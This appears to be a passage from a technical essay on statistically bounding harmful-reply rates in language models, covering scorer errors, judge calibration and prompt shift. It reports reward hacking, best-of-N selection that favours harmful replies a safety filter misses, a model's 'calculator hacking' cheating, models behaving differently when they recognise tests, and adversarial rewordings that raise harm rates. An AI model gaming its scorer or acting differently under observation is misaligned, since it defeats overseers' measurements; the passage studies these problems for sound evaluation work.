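In 30 runs with a small Qwen model and δ = 0.1, the procedure never returned a model over the limit. The exact formula for a sample with no failures supports a failure rate below 9.5%, just under the promised 10%. However, the runs reused the same data, so they were not fully independent. All 30 models also passed the held-out test, so the experiment did not show whether the test would reject a model over the limit.

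A second experiment used five limits, with one run each. HC-RLHF met all five, but Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. GPT-4 also compared the two methods' replies to 100 prompts and judged HC-RLHF's less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29.

The cost model was trained only on rankings of which reply was more harmful, without the safe and unsafe labels that set the zero point in Safe RLHF. Adding 5 to every cost would leave the rankings unchanged, so an average cost below zero doesn't show that a typical reply is harmless.

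The t-test is also wrong for rare yes/no violations. A sample without violations has an average and a standard deviation of 0, so the upper bound is exactly 0 even after ten replies. The paper suggests Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that doesn't assume a bell curve. This inequality is valid for a yes/no feature, but showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 150 million replies without a violation, compared with 30,000 for the 3/n bound.

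### Violations the scorer misses

Suppose 10% of the base model's outputs are harmful and the scorer misses 5% of those. Missed harm then makes up 0.5% of all outputs and flagged harm 9.5%. Perfect enforcement removes the flagged outputs and rescales the rest, which leaves

0.5 / (90 + 0.5) = 0.55%

of outputs harmful. A filter like the one in GUARD enforces only the scorer's verdict, so it leaves the same 0.55%. If the designer then measures the result with the same scorer, the violation rate is zero.

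The designer therefore needs a different judge, and that judge will make mistakes too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for them with a formula from 1978. Applied to harm, it reads

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The detection rate is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless replies that it flags. People label a separate calibration set to estimate both.

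When harm is rare, the corrected estimate of how often it occurs depends heavily on the judge's false-alarm rate. If a judge flags 1.5% of replies, detects 95% of harm and has a false-alarm rate of 1%, the corrected estimate is 0.53%. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5% it would be 1.06%, and with 1.5% it would be zero. Ten false alarms in a calibration set of 1,000 harmless replies are consistent with all three false-alarm rates. The confidence interval that Lee and colleagues give includes this uncertainty, and testing more replies without labelling more of them doesn't remove it. They recommend spending more of the labelling budget on whichever kind of reply, harmful or harmless, contributes most to the uncertainty, which is usually the harmless kind when harm is rare.

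The correction assumes that the judge detects the same share of harm in the test as in the calibration set. That assumption fails if the designer uses the filter as the judge. The filter detected 95% of the harm in the base model's outputs, but it detects none of the harm that got past it, so the corrected rate would be 0% instead of 0.55%.

When harmful replies are very rare, having people read every flagged reply and a random sample of the unflagged ones is more practical. If they read 3,000 unflagged replies and find no harm, they can estimate that the rate of harm among unflagged replies is below 0.1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives similar advice for medicine, where a report of no side effects means little unless readers know how thoroughly the researchers looked.

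### Why optimization can make the scorer worse

An exact projection keeps the accepted replies in their original proportions. Developers usually also want the most helpful reply, and selecting for helpfulness can favour harmful replies that the scorer missed. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied a system that samples N replies, discards those a safety classifier flags, and returns the remaining reply with the highest reward. They used 714 adversarial prompts and judged the results with a second classifier.

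The second classifier labeled 9.1% of the returned replies harmful with N = 1 and 13.4% with N = 256. When the researchers switched to another reward model but kept the same replies and filter, the share fell to 6.8%, so the ranking caused the rise. In 1.6% of the returned replies, every accepted candidate was harmful. The other harmful replies had each outscored at least one accepted safe reply.

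The effect can be much larger in theory. If 0.55% of accepted replies are harmful and each of them outscores every safe reply, the best of 256 accepted replies is harmful 76% of the time. Wachi and colleagues prove that keeping the selection close to the filtered distribution limits the rise in harmful replies for any N. But this can't remove the harmful replies that the filter accepts, and it isn't always safer. With the second reward model, a selection rule that stayed closer to the filtered distribution returned harmful replies 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for choosing the reply with the highest reward.

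Training creates the same pressure. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports that models trained with rewards from scorers of mathematical reasoning reached near-perfect scores while their true accuracy stagnated. Part of the gain in score came from changes in style. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gap between score and true quality grows as optimization gets stronger. Retraining the scorer on new human feedback slows this growth, but each round helps less than the one before.

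A scorer that works well on the base model's outputs may therefore work poorly on the trained model's. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three outputs, one of which the base model produces only 2% of the time. The reward is positively correlated with quality under the base model, but it is highest for the rare output, which is bad. Tests on base outputs would hardly reveal the error, and strong optimization would make the model favor that output. So people should label outputs from the finished model when they measure the scorer's error.

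### When the prompts change

Every bound computed from a sample holds for the prompts in that sample. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a system that answers only when its confidence passes a threshold meant to keep the risk of error below 10%. When the prompts were changed to ask for step-by-step reasoning, the same threshold gave a risk of 20.3%. Resetting the threshold with a few hundred labelled examples brought the risk down to 6.7%. A multiplier λ fitted to one set of prompts may also need refitting when the prompts change.

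Real prompts differ by time, place and type of user. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compared models trained on one group's prompts with models trained on prompts like those in the test. The mismatched models lost 73% of comparisons on average. The comparisons measured answer quality, so they are only indirect evidence about rule-breaking.

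Safety data can have similar gaps. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), harm categories that were scarce in training made up 14% of the training prompts and 39% of the test prompts. Malware and cyberattacks made up 2.1% of the training prompts and 11.8% of the test prompts. The paper's training method cut harmful replies in that category from 24.2% to 3.8%, so training can reduce harmful replies even in a category with few training prompts. But an average over the training prompts would give the category very little weight.

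A developer that already has a model in use can test a new one on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, had a new OpenAI model write the next reply, and used the rates of violations in those replies to forecast the rates after release. For violations whose rate changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction of change right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for test prompts chosen for their difficulty. The model also seemed to identify the simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as it did conversations in real use, which matters because models may behave differently when they recognize a test.

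The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. The predicted rate of calculator hacking, a form of cheating, was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments. Without those differences, the change in prompts would have thrown the forecasts off by a factor of at most about 2.5.

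A rule that holds for ordinary users may still fail for users who choose prompts to cause violations. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 harmful questions 25 times, without trying to trick the models being tested. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated rate of harmful replies rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the worst rewording. An attacker who finds such a wording can reuse it.

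They also forecast the worst case among new prompts. If F is the share of prompts with a harm rate of at most t, the chance that at least one of n random prompts has a harm rate above t is 1 − Fⁿ. The forecasts were accurate on held-out rewordings, but the split was random, so most of the new prompts probably shared a question with the old ones. The formula also assumes that prompts arrive at random, but an attacker chooses them deliberately. Developers therefore have to search for bad prompts themselves, and even a long search that finds nothing doesn't put an upper bound on the harm rate, because an attacker may search differently.

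### What to report

- **Rate per prompt group:** the violation rate with its upper bound, and the number of prompts and replies behind it. Hostile prompts need a group of their own.
- **Worst group:** its rate on fresh samples, since the group that looks worst in a noisy test may owe its place partly to chance. The worst single prompt found belongs here too.
- **Severity:** the share of replies above each harm threshold, with a separate bound for severe harm.
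- **Scorer error:** the detection and false-alarm rates on the finished model's outputs, judged by people or by a scorer that training did not use.
- **KL divergence from the base model:** the average of log(π(y)/p₀(y)) over the finished model's replies, next to the smallest value that the rule requires. A large excess means that training changed much more than the rule.
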